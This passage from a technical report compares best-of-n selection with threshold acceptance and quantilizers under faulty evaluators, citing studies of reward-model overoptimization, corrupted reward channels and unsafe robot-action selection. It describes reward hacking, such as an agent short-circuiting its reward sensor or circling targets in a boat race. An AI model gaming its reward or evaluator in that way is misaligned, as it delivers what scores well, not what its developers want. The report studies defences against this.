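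*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar argument formally. It compares a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images and may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The paper assumes that nearly all conceivable outcomes are worth about nothing, while the present is worth a good deal. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for the designer's preferences causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and produces valuable outcomes.

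This supplies Armstrong's missing premise, because weak or random behavior stays close to a present that is already much better than a typical outcome. But Marklund and colleagues limit how capable the agent is, so their result supports his restricted search more directly than it supports a threshold.

### What has to be true of the evaluator's errors

Suppose each draft's score is its true value plus an error that is independent of the true value. Then threshold acceptance and best-of-n both do at least as well on average as carrying out the proposer's first draft. Raising a draft's true value raises its score by the same amount, so a better draft is at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold or get the top score in its batch.

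Whether to select hard then depends on how often huge errors occur. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) that when the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, selecting harder eventually stops helping. Almost all options with extreme scores then have extreme errors, and their average true value falls back to that of an unselected option. When the errors are light-tailed, the developer can select as hard as they like. For example, if true values and errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any advantage in score is real on average. An option that scores 40 points above the mean is then about 20 points better than average, and the top-scored option beats a random acceptable one.

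So the objector is right when errors are independent and light-tailed. When they are independent and heavy-tailed, Armstrong is right that a moderate threshold beats a very strict one, but the strict one is useless rather than harmful. Choosing the top-scored action does harm only if whatever raises the score also lowers the true value, as in siren and marketing worlds. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* made a similar point, finding independence implausible because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains.

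*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of such a harmful error, with three possible outputs.

| Output | Chance that the model writes it | Score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, good | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary, mediocre | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Rare hack | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A threshold of 0.6 admits both the good output and the hack. Because the hack is rare, the average acceptability under this threshold is 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a first draft. Best-of-n peaks at about 0.84 when n = 4 and falls to 0.47 by n = 100, when the batch contains the hack 87% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.63 is even worse than best-of-100, since only the hack passes. But if the rare output were exceptionally good, with a true acceptability of 0.95, best-of-100 would average 0.94 and the 0.6 threshold only 0.90. The developer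 would see much the same scores in both cases, with a rare output at the top.

In a later post, *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers what one has to know to expect that maximizing a proxy will go wrong. If errors in either direction are equally likely, they cancel out in expectation, and maximizing the proxy is the best policy. Maximizing goes wrong only if the errors are lopsided. His example is a nail factory that uses the number of straight pieces of metal it makes as a proxy for the number of nails. A powerful agent that maximizes this proxy will make a great deal of metal and very few nails. The agent would score higher than its proxy score on a mirror-image goal, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. But we know that nobody has that goal, so errors in the two directions are not equally likely.

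Some natural goals do behave like the mirror image. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong gives the example of someone who cares about total welfare but maximizes a proxy, the welfare of the worst off. Total welfare can then turn out higher than the proxy suggests. Anyone who expects maximizing to cause harm is therefore claiming to know something about human preferences and how they differ from the proxy. Armstrong came to think that an agent could use such knowledge directly. When a reader asked whether careful modeling of our uncertainty could replace limits on optimization, he largely agreed, but added that some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

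Developers rarely know how the errors are distributed, though. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that for general-purpose AI, the gap between proxy and goal can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out, so nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization. The same uncertainty also makes it hard to choose the threshold for a good-enough action.

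### A guarantee when some scores are corrupt

The thread's objection concerns averages. Someone who doesn't know where the errors are may care more about the worst case, and a theorem about the worst case favors accepting a good-enough action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a corrupt state, the reward the agent observes differs from the true one. The paper's examples include a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

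They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets per step than an agent that knows all the true rewards. If any state might be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well, because for every environment there is another with the same observations and the opposite true rewards. The paper therefore assumes that at most q states are corrupt. This q is a number of states and has nothing to do with the fraction q of a quantilizer. The paper also assumes the following about the environment:

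- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- It can stay in a state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are plentiful. For any level δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more.

Maximizing agents can still fail almost completely. Suppose an agent has visited all 1,000 states in its environment, two of which may be corrupt, and settled on its favorite. Another environment in which only the favorite and the worst-looking state are corrupt could produce exactly the same observations, even though the favorite's true reward is 0.001 and the worst-looking state's is 1. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it goes to its favorite in both, and its regret in the second is 0.999. The same happens to a more careful agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence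 and maximizes expected true reward.

Everitt and colleagues call the alternative a δ-quantilizing agent. It explores until it has visited every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there. In this report's terms, this is threshold acceptance with a proposer equally likely to suggest any state.

The proof of its guarantee is short. Write |S| for the number of states and m for the number on the agent's list.

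1. At most q of the m listed states are corrupt, and at worst those are truly worth 0. Every other listed state is truly worth at least δ.
2. A random pick therefore gets an average true reward of at least δ × (1 − q/m).
3. Because high rewards are plentiful, m is at least (1 − δ) × |S|. (Corruption could also make some good states look bad and drop off the list, but each state corrupted in this way leaves one fewer to make a bad state look good, and the final bound still holds.)
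4. No agent can get more than 1 per step, so the regret is at most 1 − δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).
5. Write c for q/|S|, the share of states that may be corrupt, and x for 1 − δ. The guaranteed reward is (1 − x)(1 − c/x), which equals 1 + c − (x + c/x). It is largest when x = √c, where it equals (1 − √c)².

So with δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

The formula balances lost reward against the risk of picking a corrupt state. Settling for δ instead of 1 gives up at most √c of the reward, and the chance of picking a corrupt state is also at most √c. The second bound is the base rate of corrupt states divided by the smallest possible acceptance rate, as in the harm bound of the previous section.

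| Share of states that may be corrupt | Best δ | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For the 1,000 states with two corrupt ones, the limit is about 0.09, against 0.999 for the maximizers.

The theorem and the objection in Armstrong's thread are compatible. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were placed at random. Suppose there are 1,000 states with true rewards spread evenly from 0.001 to 1, and one of them may be corrupt. If the top-scored state is sound, a maximizer gets 1, and a random pick from the states above 0.968 gets about 0.984 on average. If the top-scored state is corrupt, the maximizer gets 0 and the random pick still averages about 0.95. The random pick therefore does better on average whenever the chance that the top-scored state is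 corrupt exceeds about 1.7%. In the shower and boat-race examples, the chance is far higher because maximizing leads to the corrupt state.

### How much the guarantee depends on its assumptions

The most important assumption is that many states have high rewards. If only ten states in a thousand pass and five of them may be corrupt, a random pick from the ten has up to an even chance of being corrupt. Everitt and colleagues note that rewards in practice are often sparse, though there are usually many ways of getting them. They speculate that their agent would do well in the boat race, because circling the lagoon scored only about 20% higher than a winning strategy. An agent willing to accept the lower score could choose from many winning routes.

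The other two assumptions rarely hold outside toy problems. An agent that can get from any state to any other can never do anything irreversible, so it can safely try every state before it chooses. An assistant can't safely delete a calendar just to see what happens.

For environments where the agent has to keep moving, the paper describes a more general agent. It groups strategies by the states that supply their reward and favors those that draw on many states. Picking at random among high-scoring strategies wouldn't work, because many of them might collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The general agent's guarantee can be much weaker, since an agent that spends most of its time traveling between rewarding states gets little from any one of them. The paper describes this agent as a theoretical construction, unsuitable for practical use.

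### Why ordinary randomness doesn't help

Many learning agents already act at random some of the time. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it values most and otherwise picks any action at random. A softmax agent may take any action, with a probability that rises steeply with the action's estimated value. Everitt and colleagues show in a small example why neither is enough. With 100 actions, one leads to a sound state with a reward just under 1, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state that reports a reward of 1 but is truly worth 0. Both agents value those 99 actions more highly, and even a completely random choice leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, so their regret is close to 1. The quantilizing agent chooses at random between the two states instead of among the 100 actions, so its regret is about one half.

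With a language model, accepting any draft that scores above a threshold has the same weakness as choosing an action at random. It selects among drafts rather than outcomes, and many of the drafts that pass may be different phrasings of one harmful plan.

The paper also reports simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each truly worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that reported 1 but was truly worth 0. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The two ordinary agents used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns the value of each action by trial and error. The bottom row of the table is an added calculation of the average for an agent that chose evenly among the tiles that pass.

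| Average true reward | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice among passing tiles | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The ε-greedy agent's observed reward averaged about 0.92, but its true reward was almost zero because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents did far better and came close to what an even choice would give. With one goal tile, two of the three fell well short of that. The theory doesn't explain this difference, since all three thresholds admit the same tiles, and the paper offers no other explanation. The theorem also doesn't cover this grid, where most tiles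 are worth only 0.1 and high rewards are scarce.

Even where the quantilizing agents did well on average, individual runs varied a lot. Each agent commits to one tile, so an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile earns almost nothing for the whole run.

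## What experiments show about always taking the top score

Whether taking the top score helps depends on the evaluator's errors, which a developer usually can't see. Experimenters can detect them with a second measure of quality that the selection rule never uses, such as an answer key, an accurate simulator or a stronger model. They treat this measure as the true value and track how it changes for the top-scored draft as they increase n, the number of drafts.

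### Overrating and decline

Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A first draft then averages 0 on both score and true value. The table gives the averages for best-of-n and for a threshold that one draft in n passes.

| n | Best-of-n: score | Best-of-n: true value | Threshold: score | Threshold: true value |
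|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.76 | 2.38 |

On average, half of the winner's score is error. This is the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of drafts, n. The evaluator overrates the best of ten by 1.09 and the best of a thousand by 2.29. The error is slightly larger under the threshold rule because it selects more strictly. But the true value also rises in every row. A developer who finds that top-scored drafts fall short of their scores has no reason to lower n unless the true value falls as n grows.

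*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general formula for bell-curve errors. The share of a high score that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. If the errors have three times the variance of the true values, a quarter of the score is real. This share is never negative, so bell-curve errors can't make the winner worse as n grows, and any decline in an experiment must come from another kind of error.

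### The 2022 experiments

In that paper, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI did find a decline. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. A language model wrote n answers to each request, a small evaluator chose the one it scored highest, and they treated the large model's score for that answer as its true value.

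As n grew, the winner's true value rose and then fell, while its score kept rising. They fitted a formula to the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the proposer, the gain in true value over a first draft is

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the evaluator. They chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If an evaluator's peak comes at n = 19, for example, the formula puts best-of-n level with a first draft again at about n = 8,100.

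Larger evaluators and more training data gave better results, though evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger proposer barely moved the peak. The large model was only a stand-in, and all the models had the same basic design, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that the large model shared with the small ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in models trained directly on preferences, without a reward model.

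### How many times the true value can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the average true value under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. They call the last case inference-time reward hacking. If the theorem holds, a developer who finds a peak can stop there, because no larger n will do better.

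The claim is stated for any bounded, non-negative true value, which is too general. Suppose drafts below the 50th score percentile are worth 0, those from the 50th to the 90th are worth 1, those from the 90th to the 99.9th are worth 0, and the top 0.1% are worth 1. Best-of-3 then averages 0.61, best-of-45 averages 0.05 and best-of-1,000 averages 0.63, so the curve turns twice, first down and then up.

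Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a version that avoids this problem. Suppose Q(u) is the average true value of drafts at score percentile u. Best-of-n picks percentile u with density n × u^(n−1), so its average true value is the integral of Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. One more draft changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, and the average true value then changes by the difference in Q between their percentiles. Gui and colleagues showed that the curve of best-of-n's average true value against n can't change direction more often than Q does. The conclusion of Khalaf and colleagues therefore holds for any evaluator whose Q changes direction at most once. This is plausible for many evaluators but has to be checked.

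The formula also shows why results at small n reveal little about results at large n, so a curve that rises up to n = 32 is weak evidence about n = 1,000. If an evaluator is badly wrong about the 1% of drafts it scores highest, best-of-5 picks one of those drafts about 5% of the time, and best-of-64 does so about 47% of the time.

Threshold acceptance depends on the same curve but averages Q evenly over the top share p. Anyone who has measured Q can calculate the true value of both rules from the same drafts.

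### How often evaluators fail at the top

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public task sets, with 32 answers to each request. For each of the 65 pairings of model and task set, they compared the four highest-scored answers with all 32. The difference equals the gain from using a threshold that passes one draft in eight instead of accepting the first draft.

It was negative in six of the 65 pairings, all on a set of programming tasks. For one of those six reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by n = 32. For three others, any selection lowered accuracy, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than a first draft. One of these three had 340 billion parameters, so a very large evaluator is not necessarily safe. The top eighth was worse than average in all six pairings, so a threshold that accepted it would also have lowered accuracy.

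In simulations, taking the top score also failed in another way. Normally distributed scoring errors are harmless if they are independent of a draft's true value, but harmful if they vary most for bad drafts, because bad drafts then get most of the extreme scores. The true value of the top-scored draft fell as the number of drafts (n) grew, even with a simulated evaluator whose ranking accuracy was 83%.

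Results also differ between evaluators on the same task. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a 3-billion-parameter language model proposing answers. With the main evaluator, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. Accuracy also declined with two other evaluators of similar size. Gui and colleagues tested four evaluators on GSM8K with up to 256 answers per problem and found no statistically supported decline.

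Gui and colleagues did find a decline on a harder set, MATH-500, when they changed what the evaluator was given. When the reward model Tulu was given both the question and the answer, selecting from its top 1% raised accuracy by 5.4 points over a first draft. When it was given only the answer, the top 1% was 3.1 points worse than average, and best-of-256 was 6.0 points less accurate than best-of-4. Most of that decline disappeared when they kept the question's place in the conversation but masked its content, so they suspect the changed message format caused some of it. A developer who tests an evaluator in one format and deploys it in another could run into the same problem.

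### Robots choosing among 75 actions

In most of these experiments, the system selects text. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied the selection of physical actions for a simulated robot arm. The tasks included putting an apple on a plate while avoiding obstacles and human hands. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, based on camera images and a written instruction. An evaluator predicted each sequence's result in a physics simulator and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carried out the top-scored sequence, and then the process repeated.

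The researchers introduced errors only into the evaluator's simulator. They either added noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. Each setting had 600 runs, ten on each of 60 tasks.

With an accurate simulator, raising the number of candidates n from 1 to 75 increased safe completion (finishing the task with no safety violation) from 43.8% to 49.8%. The share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, safe completion rose only to 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. Taking the top score still beat taking the first candidate on average, but the simulator errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four fifths of the reduction in violations.

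On some tasks, considering more candidates made results worse. In the hardest tasks involving human safety, with the simulated arm responding too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Safe completion fell similarly in a larger set of runs, from 77% to 64%. However, Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, and on other tasks the curves dipped and then recovered.

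Unsafe actions sometimes won because the progress score outweighed a violation that the evaluator had predicted, which could happen even with an accurate simulator. In other cases, the evaluator wrongly predicted that the action was safe. To isolate these wrong predictions, the researchers reused saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, kept only the candidates that the evaluator predicted to be safe, and took the one that made the most progress. This still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions at n = 5 and 161 at n = 75.

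Some of that increase may come from counting more decisions at n = 75. At n = 5, the count left out 268 decisions in which no candidate looked safe, while at n = 75 every decision had one that did. But missed unsafe choices also rose with n for the other two errors, where the number of decisions hardly changed. They rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

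Searching for the top score among candidates that pass a pass-or-fail safety check therefore still tends to select unsafe candidates that the check passed by mistake. Picking at random among the candidates that pass would remove this bias, and the share of unsafe choices would stay about the same as n grew. Khattar and colleagues didn't test this rule.

### Using fewer drafts

The simplest remedy is to stop at the n where true value peaks. Khalaf and colleagues call their procedure for this HedgeTune:

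1. Collect a sample of drafts and have the evaluator score them.
2. Get a true value for each draft from a more trusted source, such as a stronger and more expensive model.
3. Replace each score with its percentile.
4. Find the n at which the average true value stops rising, and use it from then on.

The trusted source is needed only once, but the result is only as good as that source. If the curve can turn more than once, the procedure may also find the wrong one.

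Gui and colleagues used half of the data to set a limit on n and the other half to test it. They kept n = 32 unless the top-scored eighth looked worse than average, in which case they used the n that had worked best. On the six pairings where the top eighth looked worse, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Over all 65 pairings, the gain was only 0.9 points, because most evaluators didn't need a limit.

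A limit on n still works when the same score means different things for different requests because, unlike a fixed threshold, it doesn't use the evaluator's absolute scores.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n drafts and picks one at random, with odds that rise with the score. A draft's chance of selection is proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 all n drafts are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n. With λ = 0.1, the five calendar drafts from the first section would have these chances:

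| Draft | Score | True value | Soft best-of-5 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, delete appointments | 93 | 5 | 65% | 33% |
| 4, Tuesday at 2 p.m. | 81 | 85 | 20% | 33% |
| 2, send a poll | 74 | 70 | 10% | 33% |
| 3, Monday at 7 a.m. | 63 | 40 | 3% | 0% |
| 1, e-mail everyone | 58 | 55 | 2% | 0% |

The soft rule still favors the highest score, and it sometimes picks drafts that a threshold would reject. If λ stays fixed and scores are percentiles between 0 and 1, the largest density ratio levels off as n grows, at about 10 for λ = 10, so extra drafts eventually stop making the selection stronger. A fixed threshold has the same useful property.

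Khalaf and colleagues tested top-score selection using an evaluator with a known defect. They generated 60,000 responses to one request and set each response's true value equal to its score, except at the top of the range, where a higher score meant a lower true value. Even when the defect affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true value than best-of-n from around n = 50. They also trained evaluators on preference data with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between people, and found that tuning either n or λ avoided the decline in true value. When the evaluator was wrong throughout, the best λ was 0, which ignores its scores.

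In the robot study, the gains were smaller. The table gives safe completion and then the share of runs with a violation, all at n = 75.

| Rule | Noisy positions | Arm too weak | Arm too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 44.5%, 9.8% | 48.7%, 7.8% | 47.8%, 9.5% |
| Best soft setting | 45.8%, 8.2% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 52.2%, 7.2% |

With noisy positions, the soft rule had eight more safe completions and ten fewer runs with a violation out of 600, which could easily be chance. The results for the other two errors are more convincing. But Khattar and colleagues tried four values of λ and the table shows the best for each error, so these figures also have a small winner's curse. No single λ was best for all three errors. Gui and colleagues likewise found that soft best-of-n did about as well as a limit on n, with a gain of 9.2 points on the pairings with a bad top.

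Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on safety and progress. This reversed the decline in the hardest human-safety tasks, but it cut safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% across the tasks where the simulated arm was too weak.

### Marking down uncertain scores

Another remedy keeps the search for the top score but corrects the scores first. An evaluator is probably least reliable on drafts unlike those it learned from, so a pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from its score for unusual drafts. Yu and colleagues do this as follows:

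1. Run ordinary drafts through the evaluator and record its internal representation of each one.
2. Train a small second network to predict that representation.
3. Measure how wrong the second network is on each new draft. A large error suggests an unusual draft.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the draft's score, and carry out the draft with the highest result.

In one example, the evaluator ranked a long, confident answer to a question about laundry first of 1,000 drafts even though it was wrong. The penalty moved it to 996th. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512 for GSM8K and two harder sets of problems.

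| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the evaluator's score and taking the most typical draft worked best. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K drafts, so "typical" meant roughly a tidy solution to a grade-school problem. Some of the gain may therefore come from favoring answers in the expected format. The same penalty might not catch a harmful action, especially one the proposer often suggests.

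Other penalties measure distance from the proposer directly. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compares rules that penalize drafts the proposer rarely writes, or drafts unlike the rest of the batch. It explains the benefit by imagining an adversary who can lower the true value below the score, but only within a budget. The budget allows larger reductions for improbable drafts, up to a limit proportional to log(1/π(y)), where π(y) is the proposer's probability of writing draft y. The limit is about 20 times as large for a draft with a one-in-a-million probability as for one with a probability of one half. A randomized rule with a KL penalty gives the best guaranteed result against this adversary, though the guarantee does not carry over exactly to the version that always takes the top penalized score.

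*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies pessimism to the selected distribution as a whole, using a χ² divergence penalty. The best rule under this penalty discards drafts below a cutoff and makes the others more likely in proportion to how far they exceed it. This is close to threshold acceptance, but it favors higher scores among the drafts that pass. Yu and colleagues report that the method stops accuracy from falling as n grows but struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

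A penalty and a threshold can be combined by applying the threshold to the penalized score. A fixed threshold alone favors typical drafts, but it can't separate well-founded high scores from doubtful ones.

### A fixed threshold against best-of-n

A direct test would compare the true values of actions chosen by a fixed threshold and by best-of-n, using the same evaluator and the same selection strength. No published experiment seems to do this, although several come close.

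Rho and Lee compare the rules using a separate true value, but they match the maximum number of drafts instead of the selection strength. A small language model continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier's scores determined whether each continuation was positive enough to be acceptable. A separate evaluator, trained on noisy choices based on those scores, selected among the drafts. Its zero point marked the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Under best-of-n, false acceptances rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, although the average true value also rose. The risk was highest on prompts where acceptable continuations were rare.

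Their alternative drew 16 drafts and stopped if the best one passed a threshold. Otherwise, it drew 16 more. They tried a fixed threshold of zero and a stricter one that rose with the number of drafts. The table covers 2,000 outcomes for each rule.

| Rule | Unacceptable but accepted | Acceptable but rejected | Share of accepted drafts that were unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 210 | 74 | 12% |
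| Fixed threshold | 225 | 73 | 13% |
| Rising threshold | 63 | 548 | 6% |

The fixed threshold saved 22% of the running time but didn't reduce false acceptances. The rising threshold cut them by 70% but rejected seven times as many acceptable drafts. Both rules took the best of at least 16 drafts, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the system accepted the first draft that passed.

Beirami and colleagues do match selection strength, comparing a fixed threshold with best-of-n at equal KL divergence. Best-of-n scores higher, which agrees with the calculation in the section on selection strength. But the same evaluator both selects and judges the results, so the comparison can't show how the evaluator's errors affect either method. They also report that the threshold raises the score more for the same amount of computing. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, raising the threshold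 on one score improved results on that score until they levelled off, while results on a second score got worse. This suggests that a moderate threshold can be enough, but the test didn't include best-of-n at the same strength.

The answer also depends on what "the same strength" means. Suppose a draft's true value equals its score percentile up to 0.95, and the top 5% of drafts are worthless. A first draft is then worth 0.45 on average.

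| Rule | What it matches in best-of-10 | Chance of a worthless top draft | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | | 40% | 0.52 |
| Threshold passing 10% | Largest density ratio | 50% | 0.46 |
| Threshold passing 18% | Average percentile | 28% | 0.64 |
| Threshold passing 25% | KL divergence | 20% | 0.68 |

The threshold rule does worse than best-of-10 when the two are matched on largest density ratio, and better when they are matched on average percentile or KL divergence. A fair experiment would therefore have to report more than one kind of match. If the evaluator were accurate even at the highest scores, the strictest threshold would do best and the loosest worst, as in the section on selection strength.

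An experiment comparing the two rules may not need any new drafts. Khalaf and colleagues trained their own evaluators to score a public set of 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 requests, already labelled with a stand-in for true value. Both rules could be run on those answers, at any n and any threshold, with only some arithmetic.

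## Where to set the threshold

A developer can set the threshold as a fixed score, a fixed share of the proposer's drafts, or a standard that changes with the request. The choice matters because requests differ, and each kind holds something different constant across them.

### A fixed score, a fixed share and a standard that varies

As described in the section on selection strength, a fixed threshold passes a different share of drafts on each request. Suppose the calendar assistant accepts any draft that scores 80 or more. Scores on each request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but the average is 75 on easy requests, 60 on ordinary ones and 45 on hard ones.

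| Request | Average score | Drafts scoring 80 or more | Largest density ratio | Score needed to be in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 31% | 3.2 | 88 |
| Ordinary | 60 | 2.3% | 44 | 73 |
| Hard | 45 | 0.023% | 4,300 | 58 |

A fixed score threshold selects most strongly on hard requests, which are probably also the ones the evaluator judges least accurately. Kalayci and colleagues generated 960 responses to each of 100 requests and found that the median score varied widely between requests, even with the same evaluator. They concluded that a fixed score doesn't work as a stopping rule.

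The average acceptance rate doesn't show how much acceptance varies between requests. If the three kinds of request are equally common, a threshold of 80 accepts about 11% of drafts overall, which sounds mild. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) chooses the score that rejects a planned share of reasoning steps on average, then holds it fixed, so the share rejected on any one problem can be very different.

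A fixed share has the opposite weakness. If the assistant always accepts the top tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely on any request, but on a hard request where everything the proposer writes is bad, the assistant will still accept a draft that scores 58.

A fixed threshold is easier to defend when the score means the same thing everywhere, as a well-estimated probability of success would. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) uses such a score to choose worked examples for a language model's prompt. A judge estimates the chance that a set of examples will lead the model to the right answer, and the system takes the first set whose estimate reaches a threshold. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, a threshold of 0.8 guarantees a true chance of at least 0.75. But the guarantee depends on the judge's largest error, and a strict threshold tends to select the sets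 with the largest errors.

A standard that varies with the request can come from the drafts themselves. Kalayci and colleagues compare each draft with an estimate of the 99th percentile for that request, and give it a number between 0 and 1 for how close it comes:

closeness = 2 × e^v / (e^v + e^κ), or 1 if that is smaller,

where v is the draft's score and κ is the benchmark. The fraction is the probability that a person would prefer the draft to one that scores κ, under a standard model of preferences. A developer who wants a closeness of 0.9 accepts any draft within 0.2 points of the benchmark. This adapts to each request's scale, but it still judges the proposer only against itself. The alternative is to bring in outside information about what is acceptable for the request, as Rho and Lee do by learning the boundary from people who may reject every option.

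No single threshold keeps both quality and selection strength constant, so a developer who cares about both needs a quality standard and a separate minimum acceptance rate.

### Estimating a percentile by sampling

The system can estimate p for a request by drawing some drafts, scoring them and counting how many pass, but the estimate is rough. If ten drafts out of 100 pass, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5.5% to 16%. If none of the 100 pass, the rate is probably below 3%, but it could be one in 100 or one in 10,000, and the harm bound differs a hundredfold between those two rates.

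To accept the top tenth, the system could draw 100 drafts, set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, and then draw fresh drafts until one reaches it. This takes about 11 fresh drafts on average. A smaller trial sample works much worse. If the system draws ten drafts and uses the highest score as the threshold, the average number of fresh drafts needed is infinite, because the trial sample occasionally contains a score that almost no fresh draft can match.

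There is a simpler way that needs no fresh drafts. The system draws m drafts and picks one of the k highest-scoring at random. An action y appears m × π(y) times in the sample on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/k chance of winning, so

P(y) ≤ (m/k) × π(y).

Picking at random from the top ten of 100 drafts therefore makes no action more than ten times likelier than it would be in a single draft, for any request and any evaluator. Best-of-10, the special case with k = 1 and m = 10, has the same limit. Under that limit, the average percentile rises with sample size, from 90.9 for the top one of ten to 92.9 for the top two of 20 and 94.6 for the top ten of 100, compared with 95 for an exact quantilizer. Sampling 100 takes ten times as many drafts as best-of-10.

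If the developer has examples with known outcomes, a threshold can also limit a particular kind of mistake. *StopLoss* (2026) does this for a system that abandons an AI agent's run when it looks likely to fail. The mistake to limit is abandoning a run that would have succeeded:

1. Collect runs that succeeded, and take the highest failure score that each one received at any checkpoint.
2. Sort these scores from highest to lowest.
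3. Decide what share of successful runs the system may stop, and work out how many runs that is, rounding down.
4. Set the threshold just above the next score on the list.

For example, if the system may stop at most 5% of successful runs, it can stop four out of 90, so the threshold goes just above the fifth-highest score. The same method works for accepting drafts. A developer with 90 drafts known to be bad can put the threshold just above their fifth-highest score, so that only four pass.

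Taking the highest score from each run matters because every checkpoint is another chance to make the mistake. Drawing drafts until one passes also adds chances. If 5% of bad drafts pass and the proposer writes ten bad drafts in a row, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### A threshold from the cost of searching

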